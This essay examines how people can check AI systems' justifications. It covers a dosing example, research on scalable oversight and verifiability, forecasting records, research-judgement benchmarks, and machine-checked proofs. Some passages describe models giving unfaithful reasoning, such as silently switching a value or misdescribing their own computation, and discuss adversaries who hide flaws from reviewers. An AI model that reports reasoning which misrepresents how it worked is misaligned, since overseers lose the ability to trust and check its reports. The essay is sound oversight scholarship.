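# Checking AI justifications: steps a reader can verify and facts that must be looked up

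## Two kinds of step in a justification

People rely on AI systems for work they could not easily redo themselves, such as drafting a contract, fixing a program or working out a drug dose. The system usually gives reasons along with its answer. Those reasons are its *justification*, whether or not they describe how the system reached the answer.

Most justifications mix two kinds of statement. A *locally checkable step* is one that a given reader can check using only the text and premises they already accept. A line of arithmetic is the usual example. An *externally checkable fact* is a claim that a reader can check only by consulting something outside the text, such as a document, a database, a measurement or an expert. (Complexity theorists call such a source an oracle.) A *lookup* is a single act of consulting an outside source to check one claim. A few claims, such as a forecast that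 a particular defendant will reoffend, cannot be checked either way when someone has to act on them. The two kinds of statement go wrong in different ways, so a reader who is very good at catching bad steps may still be unable to detect false facts.

### A dose, line by line

Suppose a nurse asks an AI assistant how much of an invented drug to give a patient. The assistant answers 930 mg and gives five lines of justification.

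| Line | Kind | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| The dose is 15 mg per kg of body weight | External | The drug's label |
| The patient weighs 62 kg | External | The patient's chart |
| 15 × 62 = 930 mg | Local | Multiplication |
| The limit for a single dose is 1,000 mg | External | The label again |
| So give 930 mg | Local | 930 is less than 1,000, and the rest follows from the lines above |

A full check takes three lookups and a little reasoning. If the assistant had written 15 × 62 = 830, the nurse could find the mistake by redoing the multiplication, without checking the label.

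Suppose the figure on the label is 10 mg per kg, and the assistant's 15 is wrong. 15 × 62 is still 930, which is still below the limit, so every local step holds. But the correct dose is 10 × 62 = 620 mg, so the patient gets 50% more than they should. Neither rereading the page nor giving it to a cleverer reader will reveal the error, unless that reader happens to know the drug.

Local checks sometimes expose a false fact by luck. For a 70 kg patient, the same wrong figure gives 1,050 mg, which is over the limit, so the nurse would go back to the label. At 62 kg, the result doesn't conflict with the limit. The last line also depends on the unstated premise that the standard dose suits this patient, which a reader can miss even after checking every written line. The patient may have failing kidneys or take another drug that interacts with this one.

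The example is invented, but researchers who test language models on medical calculations find mistakes in the same three parts. *MedCalc-Eval and MedCalc-Env* (2025) sorts the models' mistakes into knowledge errors (a wrong formula or rule), extraction errors (a wrong value from the patient's record) and calculation errors, which correspond to the label, the chart and the multiplication. When the models worked without help, most failures were knowledge errors, so a reader who only redid the arithmetic would miss most of the mistakes.

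### Why the line moves

Whether a step is local depends on who is reading. A pharmacist who knows the drug can see that 15 should be 10 without looking it up. A text can also contain everything needed to check a step and still be too hard for a reader to check. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) accounts for this in a mathematical model of a person reviewing an AI system's argument. Comparing two entries in a schedule is easy, for example, but a long proof may take more attention, time or knowledge than the reviewer has.

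*Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (2026) gives an example of how much a reader's own knowledge matters. A risk calculator required an input for whether a patient had high cholesterol. The notes did not give the diagnosis, but they listed atorvastatin, a drug that doctors prescribe for it. A doctor would infer the diagnosis from the drug, but the model missed it. In that study, 80 errors came from extracting patient data, as in this case, and 66 came from the calculating program the model wrote.

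If background knowledge turns a lookup into a local check, a stronger checker should do better on factual questions in particular. The evidence for this is mixed. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) used one language model to flag another's wrong answers. On trivia questions, the more capable the checker was relative to the model it checked, the better it did (a correlation of 0.63). There was no significant trend on school maths problems, but there was also none on MMLU, a set of exam questions that also require plenty of knowledge, so the difference between factual and maths questions doesn't fully explain the results.

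The line between the two kinds of step also depends on which premises the reader accepts. The weight in the chart is itself a report of what somebody read off a scale. A nurse who has seen that scale give wrong readings will weigh the patient again instead of trusting the chart. Any source can itself be checked, so in practice people stop at one they are willing to take as given.

Finally, it depends on whether the source comes with the answer. If the assistant pastes in the relevant paragraph of the label, the nurse can compare 15 with the printed figure instead of looking it up. Supplying the source can help a lot, at least when a model does the work. In *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, Krohn-Grimberghe (2026) tested a mid-range model on 1,100 cases from a benchmark of 55 clinical calculators. The model got 51.9% right from memory and 81.5% when the calculator's specification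 was attached to each question.

An attached source may be inauthentic or wrong. Krohn-Grimberghe also found more than 20 errors in the benchmark's own calculators. One calculator converted fentanyl patches with a factor of 0.13, while the current American guideline uses 2.4. In another, a misspelt variable name removed the points for liver disease for every patient who had it. Ocampo Osorio, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models*, had models write small programs so that a computer would execute each formula exactly. They audited the 55 formula texts they had been giving the models, found that 28 were wrong or incomplete, corrected them and reran the tests. A separate comparison with the medical literature raised concerns about 16 of the 55 calculators, including four that current guidelines have replaced. Exact execution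 does not prevent these problems, because a computer can run a wrong or outdated formula exactly.

### Correct, supported, faithful

People often confuse three questions about a justification. The first is whether the answer is correct. The second is whether the justification supports the answer, meaning that the answer would follow if the stated facts were true. The third is faithfulness, or whether the justification describes how the model actually reached the answer.

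The justification fully supports the dose of 930 mg, but the dose is wrong because the figure on the real label is 10. A model can also give a right answer that doesn't follow from its written steps. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, describe a model working out the perimeter of a right triangle. It gives the longest side as 16 when it should be 13, then adds up the sides using 13 without mentioning the change, and gets the right answer. This seems to be common, or at least it was in older models. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *From Scores to Steps*, regraded medical calculations by GPT-4o, checking the formula, the extracted values and the arithmetic as well as the final number. GPT-4o's score fell from 62.7% to 43.6%, though some of that drop may come from a stricter rule on rounding, since the original benchmark accepted answers within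 5%.

A reader can check a justification without learning whether it is faithful, that is, whether it describes how the model reached its answer. Barez and colleagues report what researchers saw when they traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal computation as it added 36 and 59. Part of the computation used something like a lookup table for sums of "something near 36" and "something near 60". When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one. That is a sound justification, and anyone can check it, but it leaves out a good part of what happened. Researchers disagree about how much such gaps matter. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that some of what researchers measure as unfaithfulness is only incompleteness, because any explanation in words compresses the process behind it.

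Faithfulness matters to someone who wants to predict what a model will do next, but mostly not to the nurse. Zhang and colleagues likewise ask whether a person can check what an explanation claims, since the explanation need not describe how the model produced its answer. On that approach, the reader needs to assess correctness and support, and can investigate both without seeing inside the model.

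### Inference and testimony

Philosophers have long made a similar distinction between knowing something by inference and knowing it by testimony, or on someone else's word. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, Plato and Locke ranked testimony lower because the hearer does not check the report and depends on the speaker's reliability and sincerity.

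Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argued that relying on other people's reasons is unavoidable. He held that person B can have good reasons to believe that person A has good reasons to believe a claim, even if B could never follow A's reasons. Hardwig uses himself as an example, since he struggled unsuccessfully with freshman calculus and may never be able to possess the evidence for relativity. Experts are in the same position much of the time. He reproduces the first page of a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how a given number in the paper was obtained, and notes that most footnotes are appeals to authority.

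Hardwig also describes how the two sources of knowledge combine. A knows one fact and B knows another. C takes A's fact on trust and draws a conclusion from it. D takes C's conclusion and B's fact on trust and draws a further conclusion, which E accepts from D. The dosing justification has the same structure, with two short inferences resting on three reports. When an AI system makes the reports, the weak point is the reason for trusting them. In Hardwig's account, the person who trusts a report has grounds to think that the person making it carried out the inquiry. The word "label" beside a figure gives the nurse no such grounds, since the assistant may never have opened the label, so the nurse makes up for this by looking the figure up.

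### Is checking easier than producing?

The stakes are higher when the AI system is more capable than the person checking it. Methods for supervising such a system are called *scalable oversight*. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) give the example of people with no medical training who want reliable medical advice from a language model but can't do lookups, either by asking a clinician or by reading the medical literature. They might accept only answers that the model gives consistently and backs with reasonable evidence. Bowman and colleagues warn that this may fail. The dosing example shows one way it could, since a model that has learned 15 instead of 10 can answer 15 every time. The field is still mostly experimental. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented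 case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

Much of this work assumes that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) states this assumption openly. A sudoku, for example, is much quicker to check than to solve. In a later talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike gives the example of a bug in a program, which is hard to find but much easier to confirm once somebody has pointed it out. Leike and colleagues make an exception for yes-or-no questions, where judging the answer is as hard as giving it. They think evaluation becomes the easier task again if the user also asks for an explanation, because explanations are typically easier to evaluate than to write.

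In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, alignment researcher John Wentworth objected that the intuition that checking is easier than generating comes from a biased sample. It is strongest among people who think about NP, which is roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check by definition. Wentworth's counterexample is a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running. Writing such a program is trivial, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts.

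Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied in the comments that the intuition comes from ordinary life. Reviewing a paper takes less work than writing it, and investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it. A customer who asks for a program that halts can also send it back if it's hard to tell whether it does, and ask for a simpler one.

Wentworth answered that this works badly against an adversary, who will look for a program that only seems plain. Reviewing is easier than writing only because reviewers are allowed to miss things. Christiano thought a decent chance of catching problems was enough to make delegation worthwhile, and that a second AI system could help by pointing out flaws. Whoever points out a flaw supplies a *certificate*, evidence that makes a claim quick to check. Another commenter pointed out that a certificate can show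 that a flaw exists but not that none is left, which is what the user wants to know. Christiano had looked at entries from a contest for writing innocent-looking malicious code, and found that laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly once someone showed it to them. Wentworth thought this evidence was weak because people would mostly fail to notice the cases where checking is hard.

Christiano's argument seems stronger where the checker can insist on a certificate and refuse anything obscure, while Wentworth's is stronger where one missed flaw is a disaster. Neither argument settles what happens when the page lacks the deciding information, a problem Wentworth raised in the discussion under a later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*. For example, if a biology paper reports that a certain protein affects inflammation after surgery, a reader can look for signs of statistical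 cheating, but one paper doesn't contain enough information to show whether the result is basically correct.

The label figure is a simpler example of the same thing. Anyone can type "15 mg per kg" in a second, but a nurse has to look up the dose on the label to check it. Checking a single external fact therefore takes about as much work as finding it without the assistant. An assistant can still save work by naming the right page to open or by doing the reasoning that connects the facts. A reader can also save work by checking only a sample of the facts, but this gives little protection when errors are rare. Zhang and colleagues calculate that if one of a schedule's 200 requirements fails, a conference organiser who tests one at random against fixed records has a 1 in 200 chance of finding the failure.

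## Mazes, trivia and recidivism: when an explanation lets a person check the answer

Some explanations make an AI system's answer much easier to check than to work out. Researchers have looked for such explanations in experiments where an AI recommends an answer and a person makes the final choice. They hope for *complementary performance*, where the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. If each is right 80% of the time but they make different mistakes, the pair should beat 80%, provided the person can tell when the AI is wrong.

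The results have mostly been disappointing. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) gave people help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. People and the AI together did better than either alone, but explanations brought no further gain. People who saw explanations were more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong, and accepting a wrong one is called *over-reliance*.

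*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) explains these results by proposing that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. Most of the explanations in these experiments instead described how the model had reached its answer. Fok and Weld argue that faithfulness hardly matters for a single decision, since even a faithful printout of a large model's numerical weights wouldn't help a person check the answer. They accept that faithful explanations may be useful for other work, such as debugging or auditing a model.

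### A path, a quotation and a list of weights

Suppose an AI is asked whether a maze has a route from the entrance to the exit, and it answers yes and draws one. A person can trace the line, and if it never crosses a wall, the answer is right. Without the line, they would have to solve the maze themselves or trust the AI. Every step is locally checkable because the maze is on the page and everyone knows that a route can't cross a wall.

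For a trivia question, such as where Albert Einstein was born, the AI can answer "Ulm" and highlight a sentence from an encyclopedia. A reader who trusts the encyclopedia can check the answer by reading that sentence. Fok and Weld include the condition of trust, which is important because an attached source can be fake or wrong.

Highlighting is much less useful on a film review. In Fok and Weld's example, the reviewer praises the special effects, then complains about the characters and concludes that the film was terrible. An AI that wrongly labels the review positive can highlight the enthusiastic opening, which looks convincing. The reader can discover the mistake only by reading to the end, which is the same work as labeling the review without the AI.

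A recidivism score predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The usual explanation is a list of feature weights, which shows how much factors such as the defendant's age and prior arrests raised or lowered the score. A judge could look up the number of arrests and perhaps redo the sum, but neither check would show whether the defendant will reoffend.

Feature weights sometimes expose an obvious fault. If a model diagnoses lung cancer and the highlighted patch lies outside the lung, a doctor should worry. But the diagnosis may still be right by accident, and a doctor who rejects it has to start again from the scan.

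### What a bad path leaves open

If the AI's path runs through a wall, the person knows that this path fails, but another may exist. A valid path would have shown that the answer is yes. Fok and Weld describe this as one-sided verifiability. They compare the maze to problems in computer science such as colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. A valid colouring proves that this can be done, but an invalid one doesn't rule it out.

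An AI that answers "no route exists" has no path to show as proof. On a flat maze, it could instead draw an unbroken line of wall that cuts the entrance off from the exit, which a person could check about as easily as a path. A person can therefore check either answer if the AI supplies the right kind of proof.

Fok and Weld also imagine a maze with three exits, where the task is to find the exit with the shortest route from the start. They conjecture that drawing only a path to the recommended exit would not help much, because the person would still have to work out the other two distances. They expect complementary performance if the AI draws the shortest valid path to each exit.

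That second conjecture assumes that the AI has found the shortest route to each exit, which the person would need to check. Suppose the AI draws routes of 40, 47 and 52 steps to three exits and recommends the first exit. The person can confirm that no route crosses a wall and that 40 is the smallest number. If the AI has missed a 35-step route to the third exit, both checks still pass but the answer is wrong. The person could find the missing route in the maze, but only by doing the kind of search that the explanation was supposed to save.

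### Avery and Blake

Verification can make even a poor AI useful. Fok and Weld invent two people, Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 categories. Alone, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%. Their AI is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations always let them tell whether it is right. Each accepts the AI's answer when it is correct and otherwise works alone:

- Avery: 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.82, or 82%
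- Blake: 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.55, or 55%

Avery and Blake both gain from an assistant that is wrong nine times in ten. Fok and Weld use this example to argue against a common definition of "appropriate reliance", which is accepting the AI's answer when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Avery and Blake both do this almost perfectly, yet their results are 27 points apart. Fok and Weld therefore prefer to measure how well the person and the AI perform together.

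The sums assume that Avery does equally well on the images the AI gets right and the ones it gets wrong. The pair stays at 80% if the AI recognises only images that Avery would have recognised, and reaches 90% if it recognises only images that Avery would have missed. So even when a person can verify the AI's answers, complementary performance requires the AI to be right in some cases where the person would be wrong.

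Verification isn't strictly necessary either. Bansal and colleagues' participants gained from the AI without any explanations. Fok and Weld mention photographers who know that a camera's automatic exposure goes wrong in snow and override it there. The theory is about what an explanation can add to this kind of knowledge of when a system goes wrong.

### Demonstrability

Psychologists who study groups had a similar idea much earlier. Fok and Weld trace theirs to Patrick Laughlin and John Adamopoulos, who in 1980 coined the term *demonstrability* for how far one member of a group can show the others that an answer is right. It has four conditions:

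1. The group agrees on a verbal or mathematical system, such as the rules of algebra.
2. The group has enough information to reach a solution within that system.
3. Members who can't solve the problem know enough to recognise and accept a correct solution.
4. The member with the correct answer has the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it.

Puzzles and maths problems meet these conditions well. A later study by Laughlin and Ellis found that a group could solve them if just one member had the answer. Matters of taste or judgement are at the other end of the scale, and on these the group can only look for a consensus.

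A nurse who has an AI's dosing calculation but no drug label doesn't meet the second condition, because the figure that decides the answer isn't on the page. The fourth condition fits AI less well, since it concerns a member who is right and willing to explain. Laughlin and Adamopoulos were asking how correct answers spread through a group, so their conditions don't cover a member who is wrong and persuasive.

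*Collective Versus Individual Induction* (Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead, 1991) compared groups of four with four people working separately on problems where they had to infer a rule. The groups did as well as the second-best individual at recognising the correct rule, and as well as the best individual at rejecting implausible ones. Unlike a maze answer, a proposed rule is easier to disprove than to confirm, because one counterexample disproves it but some doubt remains however many examples fit it.

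### How good is the evidence?

Fok and Weld compiled a table of experiments with 29 rows, one for each combination of study and task. For each row, they marked whether the explanation enabled verification and whether the human-AI pair achieved complementary performance.

| Enabled verification | Complementary performance | Rows | Tasks include |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 21 | Recidivism, lending, fake reviews, sepsis treatment |
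| No | Ambiguous: also seen without explanations | 3 | Sentiment, logical reasoning, image classification |
| Yes | Yes | 5 | Mazes, quiz trivia, questions about Wikipedia |

If the ambiguous rows are set aside, the five rows marked "enabled verification" are exactly the five successes. Assigning the five marks at random among the remaining 26 rows would produce this match with a probability of 1 in 65,780. Luck is therefore a poor explanation, but the marking itself could be flawed. Fok and Weld don't describe a procedure for choosing the studies or any attempt to mark the verification column without knowing the results.

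Studies by Parrish and colleagues and by Bowman and colleagues both gave people an AI's written rationales and tested them on multiple-choice questions about long texts. Fok and Weld's table marks the first study as not enabling verification and the second as enabling it. Participants in the second study could go back and forth with the AI, which may well have helped them check its answers. But that difference is easy to find important after learning which study succeeded.

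Other theories fit the table nearly as well. Of the 21 failures, 17 used feature weights, and none of the five successes did. All five successes came from questions with a definite answer that somebody already knew. Five is also a small sample. If verifiable explanations produced complementary performance only 55% of the time, there would still be about a one in 20 chance of five successes out of five.

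The cleanest evidence comes from the study in one of those five rows, *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022). Participants had to pick the true way out of a maze from four exits. The researchers set a simulated AI to be right exactly 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% people managed alone in pilot studies. Some participants saw only the AI's answer. Others also saw its path highlighted on the maze, and that path went through a wall whenever the answer was wrong.

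Highlighting the path made no clear difference to over-reliance on the AI in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares, although Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected it to help in the larger ones. It did reduce over-reliance in mazes of 50 by 50. They attribute this to effort, because following the path takes about as much effort as solving a small maze but far less than solving a big one.

They then gave other participants the same path in words (such as "left, up, right, up"). The task and the information were unchanged, but checking was now tedious, and over-reliance was no lower than with no explanation. This supports Fok and Weld's theory if "verifiable" means easy to verify. Fok and Weld accept that verifiability is a matter of degree, and suggest that a path with only 90% of its length drawn might still be useful. That makes a yes-or-no column harder to fill in fairly, because someone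 has to decide how easy checking must be to count as a yes.

People also relied less on wrong answers when solving a maze correctly earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. In a small exploratory test, the software coloured the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and over-reliance fell to zero among the 15 people who saw it. Outside an experiment, software that could detect the crossing could reject the answer without a person's help.

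The maze study is weaker evidence of complementary performance than its place in the last row of the table suggests. In an exploratory analysis, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that highlighting raised accuracy on the hard mazes compared with showing the AI's answer alone. That result doesn't establish complementary performance, which requires the person and AI together to beat both the unaided person and the unaided AI. The study provides stronger evidence that checkable explanations reduce over-reliance.

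Mazes are the most favourable case for checking an AI's answer from its explanation, because every error is visible on the page. Experiments with fact-checkers, who depend on evidence from other sources, are a harder test.

### Recidivism and chance

Four of the 21 failures concerned reoffending or pretrial detention, and better explanations might not have prevented them. Suppose 60 of every 100 defendants with the same record go on to reoffend. The best available prediction for all of them is "will reoffend", which is wrong for 40. Because all 100 have the same record, no explanation based on it can distinguish the 40 from the 60. A reader can't look up the answer either, because it depends on what the defendant does in the future.

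Fok and Weld make the same point with two identical loan applications. The AI gives the same advice on both, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. If a lender should follow the AI only when it turns out to be right, then following it was correct for one application and a mistake for the other, even though the lender had the same information both times. Fok and Weld prefer to ask whether the lender had reason to expect the AI to do better than the lender would alone.

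Checking whether a recidivism tool's risk scores are accurate requires evidence about many cases. A court can check whether, among defendants whom the tool rates at 60%, about 60 in 100 reoffend. In a single case, it can look up the arrests and dates that went into the score and redo the calculation, which catches clerical errors. But a court can see whether defendants reoffend only if it releases them, so the evidence is thinnest for those whom the tool rates as most dangerous. Even if a judge knows that the risk is 60%, no record can settle whether that justifies keeping someone in jail.

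### Forecasts and track records

The outcome of an election or a price forecast arrives too late to help someone decide whether to rely on the forecast, but a reader can check parts of the justification earlier. If an AI predicts that a bill will pass because 52 senators have endorsed it, a reader can look up the endorsements. This doesn't verify the probability, and even the outcome is weak evidence about a single forecast, since events with a 70% chance fail to happen three times in ten. A reader can, however, examine the forecaster's record on many earlier questions.

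By that standard, the best AI systems are now close to skilled people. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals led by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference far too small to show which team is better (p = 0.935). Professionals took the top four places in the individual rankings.

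Other contests have had similar results. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that the Forecasting Research Institute had announced that AI agents had probably matched skilled forecasters on the institute's own benchmark. He also reported that on 20 August a bot was leading the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, in which people and bots compete, and that AI agents held five of the top ten places.

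A track record is an imperfect substitute for checking, partly because it can go out of date quickly. The bots trailed the professionals by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 but by 1.25 in spring 2026, so anyone still relying on the 2025 record would have badly underrated them. A record also applies only to the systems it measured. In the summer 2026 comparison, a team of all 274 bots finished 12 points behind the professionals, so the results of the best ten are no reason to trust whichever bot is available.

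Fok and Weld point out that relying on past performance alone also gives up on complementary performance. Someone who always defers to the forecaster with the better record will do only as well as that forecaster. To do better, they need a way to tell which forecasts are doubtful. They might learn, for example, that a system does well on economic questions and badly on wars, and overrule it only on wars. People can oversee forecasts by keeping such records for each system and type of question and by looking up the facts a forecast cites, but forecasts about events decades away have no comparable record.

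### Research judgement

Deciding which research project is worth doing can be harder still to check, because experts may not agree on the answer even afterwards. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well AI models choose between proposals for AI safety research, which aims to prevent harm from AI systems. An AI model wrote 135 proposals. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, and four researchers scored each proposal. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

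Before the discussions, one researcher's preferences matched another's 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement rose to 68% for revised scores that a researcher was strongly confident in. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals that such a researcher had scored at least two points apart, and limited how often any one proposal could appear. They estimate that other researchers would agree with the chosen answer 77% of the time on the remaining 92 pairs. A more direct comparison, possible for only 50 of the pairs, gave 83%, according to their summary of the work.

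The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the chosen answers 60% of the time, and most of the others did about as well as chance. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of roughly ten points either way, so even the lowest score, about 41%, is consistent with guessing.

The test measures agreement with ten researchers on pairs of proposals selected because someone had a strong opinion. A model with better judgement than all ten would lose marks wherever it disagreed with them, so a low score doesn't establish that a model has poor research judgement. The models did show some plain faults. Their preferences shifted when the same two proposals appeared in the opposite order, and they gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its starting question, although the instructions warned against this.

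The researchers also had only 90 minutes to judge 15 proposals in the first round, or six minutes each. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* doubted that this sort of exercise gave the judges enough resources to form a considered opinion.

Recordings of the discussions are more informative about oversight than the scores. In 17% of disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in another 6% both found the text confusing. Rereading can resolve many of those. In 9%, someone didn't know about earlier work, which a lookup would fix. Another 23% came from different expectations, such as whether a technique would carry over to new settings, and an experiment might eventually settle some of them. In 21%, the researchers weighted importance, novelty and the chance of success differently, which they could explain to each other but couldn't settle by checking a fact.

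Some researchers have tried to replace expert opinion with an outcome. *TastyBench* (2025) used the rate at which papers collect citations, but cautions that this is probably a flawed stand-in for quality. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models write proposals from the literature available in 2025 and compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models fell well short of the human research communities. The published work can be looked up, but the comparison tests whether a model can anticipate what a field will do, and a field can neglect good ideas.

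Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, gave models and human experts a fixed research problem, let them design a series of experiments, and scored them on the results. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached the same score as the best human attempts with less than half as much computing (a ratio of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37). This is consistent with *TASTE*, because Sherburn's models were given their problem and learned from each result, whereas *TASTE* is about which problem deserves attention before anyone has run an experiment.

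Oversight of AI research is more reliable when an experiment can settle the question. In 2026 researchers at Anthropic built AI agents that search for ways to reduce known faults in a model, one fault at a time. The agents try each method in a short training run and measure the result on safety benchmarks. The researchers consider this work comparatively safe to automate because a benchmark determines whether a fix works, so an agent's mistakes are less likely to be missed than if a person had to judge the fix. People still have to decide whether the benchmark measures the fault they care about. An overseer can ask several experts to judge such questions separately and then discuss their reasons, and can look up or test any factual claims they dispute.

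## Machine-checked proofs and the Jacobian counterexample

Mathematics is the most promising subject for checking an AI system's work from the page, because a proof is supposed to contain everything that supports its conclusion. AI systems produced two results in 2026 that test how much a reader can check this way. One is a formula that a patient reader can check by hand. The other is a claim about every possible input to an algorithm, and the companies behind it supplied proofs that a computer can check.

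### A counterexample to test by hand

A polynomial map takes a list of numbers and returns a list of the same length, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Its *Jacobian determinant* at a point is a single number, calculated from how fast each output changes as each input changes. If that number isn't zero, the map is reversible close to the point, so different inputs near the point never share an output. The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, held that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map reverses the whole map.

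On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample with three inputs, which he had found using the model Claude Fable. Terence Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) gives the whole map. It turns x, y and z into three outputs, here called p, q and r:

- p = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- q = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- r = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

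To disprove the conjecture, a reader has to find two inputs with the same output and show that the determinant is a nonzero constant. The first part is easy. At (0, 0, −1/4) almost every term vanishes, and the output is (−1/4, 0, 0). At (1, −3/2, 13/2), xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2, and

- p = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4
- q = −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
- r = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

The two inputs share an output, so nothing can reverse the map.

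The determinant takes longer, but a substitution makes it manageable. Wherever x isn't zero, let s = y + 1/x and t = 1/x. Multiplying everything out gives

- p = s² + st − rs³
- q = 4s + 2t − 3rs²

The map now splits into two stages, and its determinant is the product of theirs. The first stage turns (x, y, z) into (s, t, r). Only r depends on z, at a rate of −x³, and the rates for s and t contribute a factor of 1/x², so this stage has determinant −x. The second stage turns (s, t, r) into (p, q, r). It leaves r alone, so only four rates matter: those of p and q as s and t change. Its determinant is

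2(2s + t − 3rs²) − s(4 − 6rs) = 2t = 2/x

The product of −x and 2/x is −2 for every nonzero x, whatever the values of y and z. The substitution doesn't work at x = 0, but the determinant is a polynomial, and a polynomial that equals −2 everywhere else must equal −2 there too. The conjecture is therefore false in three dimensions. It is also false in every higher dimension, because one can add inputs that the map leaves unchanged. It is still open in two dimensions.

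None of this requires any trust in Claude or Alpöge. Other people had checked the map within a day, including Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, who used a proof assistant called Isabelle. Finding the map was much harder. Tao points out that the determinant of a typical map of this degree could have more than a thousand coefficients besides the constant term, and here every one of them cancels, so a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to succeed. (The version of 21 July gives the number as 1,299, but the formula beside it comes to 1,329. A reader can catch that slip on the page too, and it affects nothing else.)

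The news of the counterexample was harder for a model to get right than the algebra. In *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, Cook (2026) describes asking Claude, a couple of days after the announcement, whether most mathematicians had expected the conjecture to be true. Claude replied that the question rested on a mistake because no counterexample existed. The announcement of a result can be checked against outside sources, and the model's information was out of date. Anyone with the formula could also have shown that the reply was wrong by doing the arithmetic above.

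### Certificates

The map is a certificate that the conjecture is false. *Certifying algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn, Näher and Schweitzer, 2011) surveys a general method for making programs produce such evidence. A certifying algorithm returns a certificate with its answer, and a simple separate check confirms that the certificate proves the answer for that input.

Suppose a program reports that 21 is the largest number that divides both 1,071 and 462. It can add the equation 7 × 462 − 3 × 1,071 = 21. The user confirms that 21 divides both numbers. Any number that divides both must also divide the left side of the equation, and therefore 21, so it can't be larger than 21. The user doesn't need to know how the program found 7 and 3.

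Mehlhorn and Näher learned the value of certificates from a bug in their software library, LEDA. An early version of its test for whether a network can be drawn without crossing lines rejected a network that can. A certifying version returns a drawing when the answer is yes and, when it is no, a specific obstruction that proves no such drawing exists. The certificate covers only the answer it comes with, so the program may still have a bug that shows up on another input.

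If the Jacobian conjecture had been true, proving it would have required an argument covering all maps rather than just one map. The second result needs the same kind of argument.

### A claim about every formula

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some setting of n on-off switches meets a list of conditions, each involving three switches, such as "a is on, or b is on, or c is off". Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ attempts. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (ETH), the conjecture that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time of at least 2^(cn) for some fixed c above zero. A clever method might reduce the exponent, but the time would still grow exponentially.

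On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, and that researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives OpenAI's running time, which is essentially 2 to the power of a constant times n × (log log n)/√(log n). The fraction shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for any fixed c > 0.

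For a single formula, a setting that meets every condition is a certificate that the answer is yes. The refutation needs much more evidence, because it holds only if the algorithm is right on every formula and fast on all large ones. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider worked out from the paper's own parameters that the version with the stated running time tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store an input large enough for the improvement to appear, so timing the program wouldn't help and the evidence has to be a proof.

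### What Lean's kernel does

Both companies wrote their proofs in Lean, a proof assistant that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows by its rules. Here is a complete proof in three lines:

```
theorem and_flip (P Q : Prop)
    (h : P ∧ Q) : Q ∧ P :=
  And.intro h.right h.left
```

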